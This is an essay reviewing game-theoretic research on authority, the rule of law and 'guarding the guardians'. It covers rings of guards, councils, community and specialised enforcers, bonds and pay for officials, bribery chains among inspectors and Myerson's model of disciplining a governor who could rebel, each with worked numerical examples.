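Mailath and colleagues define authority as the power to bring about actions by speaking. A person has authority over a set of outcomes if, for each outcome in the set, the person can send a message after which everyone does their part, whatever the others say and whatever they privately know. If three friends always eat at the restaurant that one of them names, that friend has authority over where they eat together, but not necessarily the authority to send each of them to a different restaurant.

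This definition does not settle who will have authority. If every outcome in the set is an equilibrium whatever people privately know, others could follow any person or group. Being well informed helps a person or group gain authority, but does not guarantee that the best arrangement is chosen. In one of the paper's models, three people repeatedly choose between two options. They follow the majority until a lone dissenter proves right, and then follow that person until the other two are right and the leader is wrong. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, yet in the long run the group follows the majority only 57% of the time.

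Authority also depends on how its holder uses it. In another of their examples, careful drivers want to slow down only if they expect more than half of all drivers to do so. Reckless drivers always speed. They make up a third of drivers in good times and two-thirds in bad times, and the chance of good times is one in four. Because being careful is itself evidence of good times, a careful driver raises that chance to two in five. Even if all the careful drivers slowed down, a careful driver would expect only 7/15 of all drivers to do so, which is less than half, so everyone speeds.

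A court that knows whether times are good or bad can help by announcing a speed limit only in good times. Careful drivers who hear the announcement then know that two-thirds of drivers will slow down if they do, so they obey. But if safety is valuable enough, the court will also want to announce the limit in bad times. Drivers who expect this learn nothing from an announcement and go back to speeding. To keep its authority, the court has to refrain from announcing the limit in bad times, even though an announcement would do the most immediate good then.

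Basu offers two answers to the question of who sets the focal point. The lawmaker may give something up to pass a law, which can signal what the lawmaker means to do next, although Odorović complains that Basu leaves readers unsure who the lawmaker is. People can also choose a leader in advance because they do not know which problem they will face. In Basu's example, soldiers will win a battle if they all climb the same one of ten hills, but they have no time to discuss which. They follow the commander because each expects the others to. The commander's power thus comes from the soldiers' beliefs about one another, so they could come to follow somebody else.

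### Citizens against a ruler

If a ruler's power rests on what people expect of one another, citizens may be able to limit it by coordinating. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the defence of rights as this kind of coordination. In the model, democracy is stable when officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits it places on them. But citizens' situations differ, so it is hard for them to agree on when to act without some central direction.

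In an invented example, a ruler plans to seize 3 from the farmers and 3 from the merchants. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If both do, each loses 1 instead of 3. A group that resists alone loses 4, so submission by both groups is also an equilibrium.

A clever ruler will rob only the merchants. The farmers then lose nothing by staying at home and 1 by helping, so they stay at home. They have a reason to help if they may be the next target and the merchants will defend only those who defended them, because losing 1 this year then saves them 2 next year. But if the ruler always robs the same minority, the majority never needs the minority's help, so the arrangement protects only the majority.

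Groups also need to recognise the same act as a breach. *Missing Discussions* (Gitmez, Robinson and Shadmehr, 2024) uses this idea to explain why Islamic political thought did not develop a Western-style tradition of justifying institutional constraints, although it recognised that rulers could abuse power. The paper argues that because the Sharia covered so much of life, citizens could more easily identify abuses and act together against them. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) studies the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. Publicising human rights laws may restrain a government, because well-known laws can help administrators predict whether their colleagues will refuse to take part in a violation.

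*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that law does not need a central enforcer. Ancient Athens had no specialised enforcement agency, and medieval Iceland and gold-rush California also had legal order without a state that monopolised force. Ordinary people can punish offenders by refusing to deal with them or by damaging their reputations, but they need a reason to take part and a common view of what deserves punishment. That view comes from a "classification institution", an identifiable person or body that declares which acts are wrongful. In their model, people will support this institution only if its rules have qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they do not yet know how to create such an order where none exists, after two decades of largely failed attempts in poor and formerly communist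 countries.

Rulers can also use expectations to keep citizens from acting together, as Basu shows in his Incarceration Game. Ten million citizens want to remove a tyrant, and one million protesters would be enough. Each citizen values protesting at 100 and would suffer 200 in jail, so a citizen stays at home if the chance of arrest is at least one half. The tyrant can jail only ten people. Arresting protesters at random would deter nobody, and naming twenty likely targets would deter only those twenty.

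The tyrant then promises to jail the ten oldest protesters. The ten oldest citizens stay at home, since they would certainly go to jail. The next ten realise that they would now be the oldest protesters, so they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies down to the youngest citizen, so nobody protests.

Read literally, this requires a very long chain of reasoning. To bring the protest below a million, the argument has to pass through about 900,000 groups of ten, each relying on what all the older groups will conclude. Basu notes that a tyrant can use a cruder order, such as opposition leaders first and then journalists, and that people unsure of the others' reasoning may still be too frightened to protest. A tyrant with more prison places also needs fewer steps. With 100,000 places and groups of 200,000 people, 46 steps would be enough. The scheme can fail if enough people protest whatever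 the risk, and Basu mentions Gandhi and Mandela as people whom threats might not have deterred.

### Stable and unjust rules

A stable equilibrium can be terrible. Mailath and colleagues point out that the American constitution forbade the government to take property without due process, yet during the Second World War officials imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property, and the courts, including the Supreme Court, went along. For much of an earlier period, a Black man in parts of the United States who told a white man what he thought of him risked being hanged. The law called this murder, but a police officer who arrested the killers would probably have faced a jury that did not consider it a crime. These practices lasted because, as with good laws, nobody could gain much by departing from them alone.

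Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that a theory of stability should not rule out bad institutions, since bad institutions often survive. Judging them requires a separate standard of justice. Efficiency cannot be that standard because, as Basu observes, a society that exploits one group may still be efficient, in the sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing.

A more hopeful reply is that people who depend on one another to enforce the law have some reason to treat one another fairly. But this dependence also ties people to laws that hurt them. *The logic of commitment*, a book chapter on the rule of law, calls commitment a double-edged sword, because citizens who abandon an inconvenient law weaken their ability to rely on one another when the law serves their interests. The example of the farmers and merchants suggests another limit, which is that a group can bargain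 for fairer treatment by withholding its help only if others need that help.

The theory explains why reform is hard and what it requires. In Basu's river example, an owner who starts treating waste alone loses by it, so at least two of the three people must change together. Moving from dumping to the clean equilibrium raises each owner's payoff from 2 to 7 but lowers the official's from 2 to 1. The official therefore has a reason to preserve the old expectations, perhaps by not punishing the first few dumpers after the law passes.

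Announcing a new law may not be enough to overcome such doubts. In *Republic of Beliefs*, Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021) tested Basu's theory by systematically changing what participants in an experiment believed about the legal environment. They concluded that beliefs matter greatly and that an anti-corruption law alone is not enough to bring about the better equilibrium, especially where enforcement is leaky. Basu's lecture gives an example of leakage from India, where 54% of the grain in the public distribution system went astray in 2004–5 and about 44% three years later.

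Basu recommends guarding against tyrants by agreeing on limits before anyone takes power, though he says he has no other solution to the Incarceration Game. He also sees a difficulty with this advice, because if the game of life already includes everything people can do, nobody can step outside it to choose better rules. An agreement to limit future rulers is another move in the same game, and it will hold only if people still have reason to honour it once a ruler is in office.

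## Guardians who watch one another

An agreement to limit a ruler depends on people who will act when the ruler breaks it, and often those people are other officials. Hurwicz mentions a circle in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He does not work out when this would keep the guards honest.

### When a ring of guards holds

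An illustration with invented numbers gives one answer. Every night each guard decides whether to check on a colleague, and checking costs *c* in effort. If a guard skips the check while the next guard in the ring is checking, the next guard notices with probability *q*, and the lazy guard loses *V*, perhaps a well-paid job. Skipping therefore saves *c* and costs *qV* on average. Checking by all three is a Nash equilibrium if

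*qV* ≥ *c*.

With *c* = 1, *q* = 0.2 and *V* = 10, a guard who skips a check saves 1 but loses 2, so each guard checks as long as the others do.

But if nobody checks, nobody notices neglect. A guard who starts checking alone loses 1 and gains nothing, so universal neglect is also an equilibrium. A larger penalty helps only by making guards willing to check when they are less sure that others will. A guard who thinks the next one is checking with probability *r* will check if *rqV* is at least *c*, which here requires *r* to be at least one half. Raising the penalty *V* to 50 lowers that threshold to one tenth, but no penalty lowers it to zero.

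Neglect can also spread around the ring. Suppose everyone learns that guard 3 has stopped checking. Guard 2 now risks nothing by stopping, so guard 1 risks nothing either, and once guard 1 stops, guard 3 has no reason to start again.

The example also assumes that somebody imposes the loss *V*. If guard 2 finds guard 1 asleep, guard 2 may lose a friend by reporting it, but will still report if silence is risky enough. Suppose that guard 2 loses 1 by reporting and has the same 0.2 chance of losing 10 by keeping quiet. The average loss from silence is then 2, so guard 2 reports.

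Singh and Garfield (2022) describe a general form of this idea, in which punishing offenders is itself a norm and people punish to avoid being punished. As they note, this could stabilise any behavior, so it could support a corrupt rule as easily as a good one. They did not find this pattern among Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia. In a sample of 444 transgressions, they found no evidence that third parties punished anyone directly, and most victims and aggrieved parties demanded payment instead.

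A ring of three guards has a further weakness. If guard 1 fails to check guard 3, guard 2 should report it, and if guard 2 keeps quiet, guard 3 should report guard 2. But guard 3 has the least reason to complain, because guard 1's failure leaves guard 3 free to misbehave.

### From a ring to a council

Myerson points out that watching a guard includes checking how that guard watches others. Guard 3 cannot tell whether guard 2 was right to stay silent without knowing what guard 1 did. In a longer ring, the same reasoning extends from guard to guard until each needs to know what all the others did. Ten guards in a ring have ten watching relationships, but if each had to follow the other nine separately, there would be ninety. It is easier for all ten to hear the evidence together in one room.

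Myerson therefore thinks the guardians at the top of a state must judge one another collectively, in something like a court. Each member has a right to a trial before losing any privilege, and the others can see whether the judgment was fair. Less formal groups may do the same through regular meetings or gossip.

Council members can also be punished for an unfair judgment by losing trust in one another. If they see that they have wrongly condemned a colleague, each may start abusing power while it lasts. Myerson assumes that such a group would soon lose power to a rival faction. Each member is then safe because mistreating one of them would endanger the privileges of all. Fear of losing power this way can also make rulers keep their promises to the courtiers they depend on.

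This protection is weaker if the faction has no serious rivals. It also protects only the members, because councillors who agree to rob the public and share the proceeds fairly give one another no reason for distrust.

Some theoretical work supports letting everyone use the same evidence. Many models of cooperation assume that people help those with good reputations and refuse to help those with bad ones. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* notes that cooperation breaks down in such models when people rely on private monitoring instead of a public record. If Ann thinks Ben is a cheat and refuses to help him, Carl, who thinks well of Ben, may conclude that Ann is the cheat.

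An outsider who wants to control a council may have to corrupt only one institution. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan studies this danger through a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. If the judges in a capital case voted unanimously to convict, the accused went free. Dewan argues that this was the best response to the risk that someone had captured the judges, because captured judges would all vote the same way.

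A unanimous conviction might be a sign that a court has been captured. If 23 honest judges each reach the right verdict nine times in ten, independently of one another, they will all vote to convict a guilty person only about 9% of the time. If one court in ten is captured and always convicts unanimously, more than half of all unanimous convictions will come from captured courts, even if every defendant is guilty.

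This reasoning is in tension with Myerson's. Judges who hear the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes, so an honest council will agree more often than 23 independent judges would. Hearing the evidence together lets members check one another, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell honest agreement from capture.

### Communities with and without guards

Some groups may not need separate guardians. Hurwicz cites *Covenants with and without a sword*, a 1992 experimental paper by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, which stressed enforcement by the members of a group and rejected Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements need a sovereign to enforce them. The members still need a common view of what deserves punishment, as Hadfield and Weingast argued. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* notes that communication helps people cooperate in laboratory experiments, and that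 one obvious function of talking is to establish shared rules.

*Guards vs Vigilantes*, by Breen and Tavoni, compares two ways of protecting a shared resource such as a forest or fishery. The users can punish people who take too much, as in the lobster fisheries of Maine, or use a tax to pay guards, as in the Swiss mountain community of Törbel. The model assumes that people gradually switch to whatever behavior gives them the highest payoff.

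Under both systems, a community in which everyone takes too much will stay that way. Paid guards make restraint easier to maintain, because the tax takes part of the extra profit from overuse. But they also allow a new kind of failure, in which only guards and over-users remain. The guards live on taxes from the overuse and punish it, though not enough to stop it.

Suppose over-users put in twice the permitted effort and the tax is 20%. By Breen and Tavoni's formula, this bad state can last if a punishment hurts the offender more than twice as much as it hurts the guard. With a 50% tax, more than half as much is enough. A well-funded guard force can therefore be easier to trap in this state than a poorly funded one.

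### How the community can discipline its enforcers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask which mixture of punishment by guards and pressure from the community produces the most cooperation. Their simplest model has *k* producers and one enforcer, who interact repeatedly and see everything the others do. In each round, each producer chooses a level of effort *x*, which lowers the producer's own payoff by *x* and raises everyone else's, including the enforcer's, by *f*(*x*). The enforcer then decides how severely to punish each producer. A punishment that lowers the enforcer's payoff by *y* lowers the producer's by *g*(*y*). If they met only once, the producers would make no effort and the enforcer would punish no one.

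When punishment is effective enough, the best arrangement is simple. The enforcer punishes a producer who shirks once, as harshly as the enforcer can be induced to, and in the next round everyone goes back to work, including the offender. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop working for good. With δ measuring patience, as at the toll bridge, the highest effort this arrangement can sustain satisfies

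*x* = *g*(*y*) and *y* = *k f*(*x*) × δ/(1 − δ).

In the first equation, the punishment equals what a producer saves by shirking. In the second, the enforcer loses exactly as much by punishing as it would if the producers never worked again.

As an invented example, let *f*(*x*) be the square root of *x*, let *g*(*y*) equal *y*, and let δ be one third. With twelve producers, the arrangement can sustain an effort of 36 from each. A producer who shirks saves 36 but receives a punishment of 36. The enforcer loses 36 by punishing, but receives 6 from each producer in every round, or 72 per round. The later rounds are together worth 36 to the enforcer today.

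The group could instead make the enforcer a thirteenth producer. Its members could then deter shirking only by threatening to stop working if anyone shirked, which can sustain an effort of 16. The table compares the two arrangements for this group and for a smaller one.

| | Group of 7 | Group of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort per producer, no enforcer | 4 | 16 |
| Effort per producer, one enforcer | 9 | 36 |
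| Total payoff per round, no enforcer | 56 | 416 |
| Total payoff per round, one enforcer | 54 | 432 |

The enforcer increases effort in both groups, but in the smaller one the extra effort does not make up for the loss of a worker. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that an enforcer raises cooperation if the group is large enough, its members patient enough or punishment effective enough. But in the group of thirteen, the enforcer takes more than the group's whole gain. Each producer gets 30 a round instead of 32, while the enforcer gets 72, so everyone would want to be the enforcer.

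If the community also punishes shirkers, the enforcer will spend less on punishing them. Suppose that after the enforcer has punished a shirker, the other eleven producers stop working for one round while the shirker makes amends by working as usual, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call repentance. The shirker loses benefits worth 22 today, but so does the enforcer, who will therefore spend only 14 on punishment instead of 36.

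In the example, each unit that the enforcer spends hurts the offender by 1, so the total penalty is 36 with or without the stoppage. If each unit hurt the offender by 2, stopping work would reduce the penalty from 72 to 50. If each unit hurt the offender by only one half, stopping work would raise the penalty from 18 to 29. Community punishment therefore raises the total penalty when the enforcer is ineffective and lowers it when the enforcer is effective.

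Spreading the enforcer's punishment over several rounds would not help either. An offender who still had punishments to come would be less willing to go back to work, and would face a smaller total penalty for shirking in every round.

When enforcement is weak, the best arrangement adds some repentance, and when it is weaker still, the other producers stop work completely for a round. If enforcement is almost useless, the group does nearly as well with no punishment except the threat to stop cooperating. If the producers can exclude an offender without also depriving the enforcer, ostracism replaces repentance.

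Enforcement is weak, in the sense used here, when finding, catching and punishing offenders takes a lot of the enforcer's resources. Enforcement in early societies could be weak in this sense despite their fearsome instruments of torture. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that modern societies may rely more on police and courts because enforcement now takes fewer resources. They also mention Avner Greif's comparison of medieval merchants, in which the Maghribi traders relied on private arrangements and the Genoese on public institutions. The public institutions proved more efficient as trade expanded.

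Producers can discipline a lazy enforcer by withdrawing cooperation, because enforcers live on what producers make. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also describe a hierarchy in which each level of enforcers punishes the level below, while the threat of a general collapse disciplines the top. Society then falls apart only if a police officer fails to act and every level above fails too. In another version, colleagues punish an enforcer who fails to punish a shirker, and the enforcer also suffers one round without production before cooperation resumes.

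This arrangement copes well with mistakes. If ordinary people rely on the threat of collapse to discipline one another, a single error can start the collapse, much as small offences have started feuds in places with weak states. With an enforcer, the producer and the enforcer must both err to start it. If each errs independently once in a hundred opportunities, both err once in ten thousand.

If enforcers do misbehave, the threat of collapse has the same weakness as the magistrate's threat in the river example, because everyone would gain by forgiving them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge earlier work by Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu, which found that threats of spreading collapse fail when people can renegotiate.

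The producers must also be able to see what enforcers do. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that the same threat would stop enforcers from robbing citizens if robbery is as easy to observe as a failure to punish. Robbery may often be harder to observe, since a police officer can demand money from a shopkeeper in private.

Other versions of the model relax the assumption that everyone sees everything. If people see only their own interactions and their partners' most recent ones, a more complicated system of punishments can sometimes do better than the simple one. In one example, it raises effort from about 493.827 to 493.830, so the simple system does almost as well.

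### Enforcers who keep peace among themselves

In *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) consider a population in which producers know too little to discipline anyone, so the enforcers have to discipline one another, which they do by fighting.

In each round of the model, producers first meet in pairs, and each decides whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. An enforcer then taxes each pair and can punish either producer. Finally, the enforcers meet in pairs, and each can attack the other to steal tax revenue. An enforcer who is attacked loses *l* in addition to any stolen revenue.

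An honest enforcer pays a cost *f* for information about clients and colleagues, punishes every producer who cheats and no one else, and attacks only enforcers in bad standing. An enforcer who breaks any of these rules, or fails to attack a colleague in bad standing, falls into bad standing for a set number of rounds and is attacked by the other honest enforcers. This gives each enforcer a reason to punish, which was missing from Hurwicz's ring.

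Full cooperation can be an equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue and two conditions hold. First, the loss *l* from an attack must be more than twice the cost *f* of information and more than twice the cost *v* of punishing a client. Second, the punishment *p* must be greater than what a producer keeps after tax by cheating, so *p* > (1 − τ)*c*, where *c* is the amount saved by cheating and τ is the tax rate. The main simulation uses *l* = 5, *f* = 0.3, *v* = 0.1, *p* = 2, *c* = 1 and τ = 0.3. These values meet both conditions easily, since 5 is more than 0.6 and 2 is more than 0.7.

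As in the ring, there is always a bad equilibrium, in which enforcers never punish cheating and always attack one another, and producers always cheat. To find out which equilibrium is more likely to emerge, Mohlin and colleagues let people switch to strategies that are doing well. In a simplified version of the model, honest enforcers take over once their share of all enforcers passes roughly *f*/*l*, which is only 6% with the values above. A few honest enforcers are enough because a dishonest one loses so much each time it is attacked.

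The good equilibrium also supports more enforcers. With the same values and a payoff of 2 for producers who get nothing from their partners, the formulas imply that enforcers make up about 28% of the population, compared with 9% in the bad equilibrium. Producers are still better off in the good equilibrium, where they keep 3.5 after tax instead of 1.4.

Mohlin and colleagues then simulated 50 people over a million periods from seven random starting points, allowing for mistakes. With the main parameter values, cooperation and honest enforcement dominated. In a harsher setting, the benefit of cooperation fell from 4 to 3, and the payoff people gave up to cooperate rose from 1 to 2. Getting information and punishing others also reduced their payoffs more, and attacks did less damage. Cheating and predatory enforcement dominated in this setting, even though the threshold had risen only from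 6% to 10%. A low threshold therefore does not guarantee a good outcome when people make mistakes and experiment.

The enforcers might also agree on a less useful standard. Mohlin and colleagues tested a "parochial" rule, under which enforcers respect colleagues in good standing but ignore how those colleagues treat producers. When this was the only reputation system, producers mostly cheated. When it competed with the honest rule, cooperation still dominated in the main setting, but cheating was slightly more common than cooperation in the harsher setting.

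Their real examples of enforcers who police one another include the Sicilian mafia, whose members enforce illegal deals for a fee. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a commission of mafia families regulated killings and punished members who broke its rules, but the families still went to war in 1961–1963 and 1981–1985. The Mexican mafia, a prison gang, earns money by taxing drug dealers, and its constitution forbids members to steal from one another.

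These cases support the claim that armed guardians can restrain one another without a state above them. They are less encouraging for the people who pay the enforcers. The tax rate in the model is fixed, whereas a real mafia can agree to raise it. The model also gives every informed enforcer an accurate record of who is in good standing, but a corrupt group would have good reason to tamper with that record.

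### Reputation as the base

Somebody has to keep such records and do the other work institutions rely on. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2024), in *The social leverage effect*, argue that reputation can motivate people to do this work even when it is too weak to stop the original offence. Their example comes from rural Japan, where villagers shared forests and each gained by taking too much. Offenders were hard to spot in a large forest, so the villages hired "detectives" to catch and fine them. The detectives were few and easy to watch, so one who abused the job risked a hard-earned reputation.

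In the model, people can cooperate in two ways. They sometimes have the chance to honor a stranger's trust at a loss to themselves, and at other times to contribute to an institution that leaves cheaters worse off or makes cheating easier to observe. In both cases the only reward is a better reputation, which makes future partners more likely to trust them. People differ in their patience, and only those who care enough about future trust will accept a loss now to earn it.

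Lie-Panis and colleagues measure the difficulty of cooperation by its cost divided by the expected reputational reward. At a difficulty of 0.5, at best only people who value a coin next round at half a coin today or more will cooperate. At a difficulty of 1 or above, nobody is patient enough to cooperate. In their main numerical example, contributing to the institution costs a third as much as repaying trust and is three times as likely to be observed, so it is about nine times easier. If repaying trust has a difficulty of 2, contributing has a difficulty of about 0.22 before any fines, which is low enough for many people to contribute.

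The institution must also turn small contributions into strong incentives. When each unit contributed produced three units of incentives, some cooperation survived even at difficulties above 3. When each unit produced only a third of a unit, the institution hardly helped. The institution also depended on patience, because impatient people did not contribute. Where people were patient and cooperation was already easy, the institution reduced average payoffs by up to 1%, because people contributed to monitoring they did not need.

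In an essay reprinted in Labaree's *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians*, Lie-Panis applies the result to Juvenal's question. Lie-Panis argues that the regress is finite because each level of oversight leaves fewer people to watch and makes their actions more visible. Supervisors check aircraft mechanics, airlines check supervisors, and national authorities check airlines. Reputation alone can discipline the few officials at the top because their failures make headlines.

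Aviation suits this argument because crashes are public. An intelligence agency also has fewer people at the top than at the bottom, but the actions of those at the top are usually harder to see. The argument holds only if visibility increases at each higher level, and having fewer officials does not guarantee that.

Experimental evidence for reputation is also mixed. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six, in which each player was tempted to cheat. Players who learned the results of every game in their group cooperated no more than those who learned only the results of their own games. The players had no institution to contribute to, so the experiment does not test the leverage effect itself, but it casts doubt on the assumption that people will cooperate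 because others can see their record.

Lie-Panis and colleagues present no new data, and they leave the possibility that people might subvert the institution for personal gain to later work. Their detectives would be a good first case to study. According to Lie-Panis's essay, detectives could demand cash and sake from villagers they caught, so a neighbour who saw a detective riding home with sake would have had trouble telling whether it was a fine or a bribe.

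## Rewards and penalties for those at the top

The Japanese villages could also have tried to keep their detectives honest by making the job too valuable to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed this for enforcers in general. Suppose an official can gain *b* by abusing the job, but will lose a reward *W*, such as a pension, if somebody discovers the abuse. If the chance of discovery is *p*, an official who cares only about average gains does at least as well by staying honest when

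*pW* ≥ *b*, or *W* ≥ *b*/*p*.

If the gain from abuse is 10 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the reward must be at least 100, or at least 500 if the chance is one in fifty. Myerson concludes that the people at the top of a state will be a very well-rewarded elite, because they have the most to gain from abuse and can often hide it. They defend the constitution partly to keep their privileges. He counts the Founding Fathers as part of the American constitution, as essential as its text, because the rules depended on particular people who expected to benefit from holding office under them.

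Becker and Stigler would recover the cost by charging for the post. A new official pays a bond of 100 and gets it back on retirement if no evidence of abuse has appeared. Apart from interest, honesty then costs the public nothing. But the scheme excludes candidates who do not have 100, however honest they are.

William Black objects that selling offices is usually a crime in the United States, and that it brings institutions into contempt and breeds corruption. An auction could also attract the wrong people. With 100 at stake, a candidate who hides abuse so well that the chance of discovery is only one in fifty expects to gain 10 from the abuse and lose 2. The post is worth 8 more to this candidate than to an honest one, who therefore can't bid as much. A fixed bond avoids the bidding, but it does not deter someone this good at hiding abuse.

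Governments have more often tried the simpler remedy of higher pay. In *Corruption*, a review of economic research, Mishra (2004) mentions that China's Qing dynasty raised officials' salaries substantially to reduce corruption, including through payments known as "honesty nourishment". A comparison of 28 countries found less corruption where public salaries were higher relative to manufacturing wages. But corruption may be partly a cause of low pay, since corrupt countries tend to be poor and have little money for salaries. Two other studies found no strong support for the link. Mishra adds that high pay fails when detection is unlikely, and may raise the bribes officials can demand.

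### The temptation to convict

A bond deters abuse only if honest officials can expect to get it back. Suppose a ruler judges the officials he appoints, and collects a bond of 100 from a replacement each time he dismisses one. An official can gain 10 by stealing. The ruler convicts one thief in ten, but also one honest official in twenty, to collect another bond. Stealing then raises an official's chance of losing his bond from 5% to 10%, which adds 5 to his expected loss, less than the 10 he gains. If the ruler convicts everyone, the bond gives officials no reason to be honest.

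Ordinary citizens can face the same temptation. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, considers a town whose residents appoint an official to run public services. Each new official pays for the post, and the residents share the money. Once paid, they would gain by dismissing the official and selling the post again. An official who expects this will steal the budget instead of spending it on services. The town may therefore do better to ban such payments, even though the payments would otherwise let it recover the cost of keeping officials honest.

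### When the inspector's inspector takes bribes

A judge can also profit by letting guilty people go. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that earlier models had left out a recursive problem. An auditor bargaining over a bribe has to consider that he may be caught taking it and would then have to bargain over a second bribe, this time as the one paying. According to Pramanik (2022), in *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery*, the 1992 model uses Nash bargaining, which in simple cases over money means the two sides split the gain equally.

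A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the recursion works. An inspector catches a factory polluting, and the fine is 100. If nobody watches the inspector, a bribe of 50 instead of the fine leaves both the factory and the inspector 50 better off.

Now add a second inspector, who catches the first taking a bribe one time in five. The fine for taking a bribe is also 100, but the second inspector is corrupt too and will settle for 50. The first inspector therefore expects to lose 10 on average, and the factory has to pay 55 to leave both sides with a gain of 45. With a third corrupt inspector above the second, the factory pays 55.5. In an endless line of inspectors, everyone who gets caught pays the same bribe *B*. If *F* is the fine and *q* the chance that the next inspector catches the last, an equal split requires

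*F* − *B* = *B* − *qB*, so *B* = *F*/(2 − *q*).

This gives a bribe of about 55.6. An endless line of corrupt inspectors is therefore hardly better than two, but even one corrupt inspector deters pollution somewhat, because the factory still has to pay for polluting. Suppose the factory saves 40 by polluting and the first inspector catches it half the time. Polluting would cost it an average of 50 in fines if the inspectors were honest, which would be enough to deter it, but costs only about 28 in bribes if they are corrupt, so it pollutes. If all the fines rose to 150, the average cost of the bribe would be about 42, and the factory would stop.

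Mishra likewise argues that bribery dilutes enforcement without ending it, and that a large enough fine could restore compliance. But a fine cannot exceed what the offender can pay. According to *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement*, how the inspectors are organised matters most when rewards or penalties are limited in this way.

The town can also reward inspectors for honest reports. A lone inspector would need a reward of more than 100, because the factory would pay up to 100 to avoid the fine. With the corrupt inspectors above, the first needs only about 89, since an inspector who takes a bribe now risks having to pay one to the next inspector. If inspectors at every level receive the reward, anything above (1 − *q*)*F*, or 80, is enough, because an inspector who takes a bribe can no longer bribe the next. The reward needed falls as detection improves and rises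 with the fine, because people will pay more to avoid a larger fine.

When inspectors catch one another often, the reward can be small. If *q* is 0.9, the factory pays a bribe of about 91, but the inspector who receives it expects to keep only about 9 after passing on the rest. A reward just above 10 at every level would stop the bribery. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998), a study of tax evasion, credits Basu and colleagues with the general result that a small reward can stop a large leak, because each person in a chain usually keeps only a small part of the bribes. Pramanik describes an Indian police officer who lowered the bribe he wanted for approving a passport but said he could not waive it because he had to share it with other officers.

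The effect of a reward also depends on what it is paid for. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* finds that if auditors are rewarded for the evasion they detect, no number of levels can keep reports truthful in the long run. The toll bridge example suggests a reason, since an inspector paid for catching thieves earns nothing once the thieves have stopped. Tying the reward to the tax collected can keep reports truthful. But rewards for finding offences also encourage inspectors to accuse innocent people, or to demand money for not accusing them. Mishra doubts that one scheme can generally prevent both collusion and extortion.

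### A governor who could rebel

Officials near the top may be able to resist punishment. Myerson extends Becker and Stigler's theory to a governor who runs a province for a leader. The leader cannot see whether she governs well, but he can see crises, such as riots. Crises occur at an average rate of α a year if she governs well and at a higher rate β if she is corrupt. Corruption brings her hidden benefits worth γ a year. She could also rebel openly, which would be worth *D* to her.

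The leader controls her through what Myerson calls her credit, which is the value today of all the rewards she can expect. Each crisis must reduce this credit enough to make corruption unprofitable. Corruption adds β − α crises a year, so the penalty for each has to be

τ = γ/(β − α).

If α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and γ is 2, corruption causes an extra 0.4 crises a year, and the penalty is 2/0.4 = 5.

Let rebellion be worth 20. The governor learns of a crisis shortly before the leader does, so she has time to rebel before he can punish her. To prevent this, her credit must still be worth at least 20 after the penalty, and therefore at least 25 before it. The leader can offer that much only if she believes he will pay. If *H* is the largest debt that governors trust him to honour, the scheme is feasible only if

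*H* ≥ *D* + τ,

which here means that *H* must be at least 25.

When a governor has a credit of 27, a crisis should reduce it to 22. But she cannot keep governing with 22, because another crisis would reduce her credit to 17 and she would rebel. The leader therefore calls her to court for a trial, during which she cannot rebel. He reinstates her with a credit of 25 with probability 22/25, or 88%, and otherwise dismisses her with nothing. Her expected credit going into the trial is the required 22.

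| Credit before the crisis | Average credit after it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | She stays in office with 35 |
| 30 | 25 | She stays in office with 25 |
| 27 | 22 | Trial, with an 88% chance of reinstatement at 25 |
| 25 | 20 | Trial, with an 80% chance of reinstatement at 25 |

The trial's outcome must be uncertain. If the leader always dismissed a governor after a crisis at this level of credit, she would rebel and take 20 instead of going to court. If he always reinstated her at 25, she would lose only 2 from a crisis. She would then lose 0.8 a year on average from corruption and gain 2, so she would be corrupt. A real court is unlikely to decide at random, but a governor on her way there must be similarly unsure of the outcome.

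The leader spends least by paying a governor no cash until her credit reaches *H*. Suppose *H* is 40 and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. A new governor who starts with a credit of 25 and has no crises works for about seven years before she is paid. After that she gets 2.5 a year until the next crisis. She would face a trial only after four crises in quick succession, whereas if *H* were 25, every crisis would lead to a trial.

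A higher *H* therefore saves the leader money because he dismisses governors less often, and each new governor needs a promise of 25 but can pay only part of it in advance. But it also leaves him deeply in debt to governors who are hard to remove. Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, finds that high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy in the long run. When corruption does little damage, it can be efficient to forgive some of the losses of governors with low credit.

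### Why the leader needs a court

The leader has a stake in the outcome of these trials. Suppose a candidate can pay 8 for the governor's post. If the leader reinstates the old governor, he owes her 25. If he dismisses her, he owes the new governor 25 but receives 8, so he always prefers dismissal. An honest trial would also dismiss the governor 12% of the time, so other people cannot detect cheating from the result alone and have to watch the trial itself.

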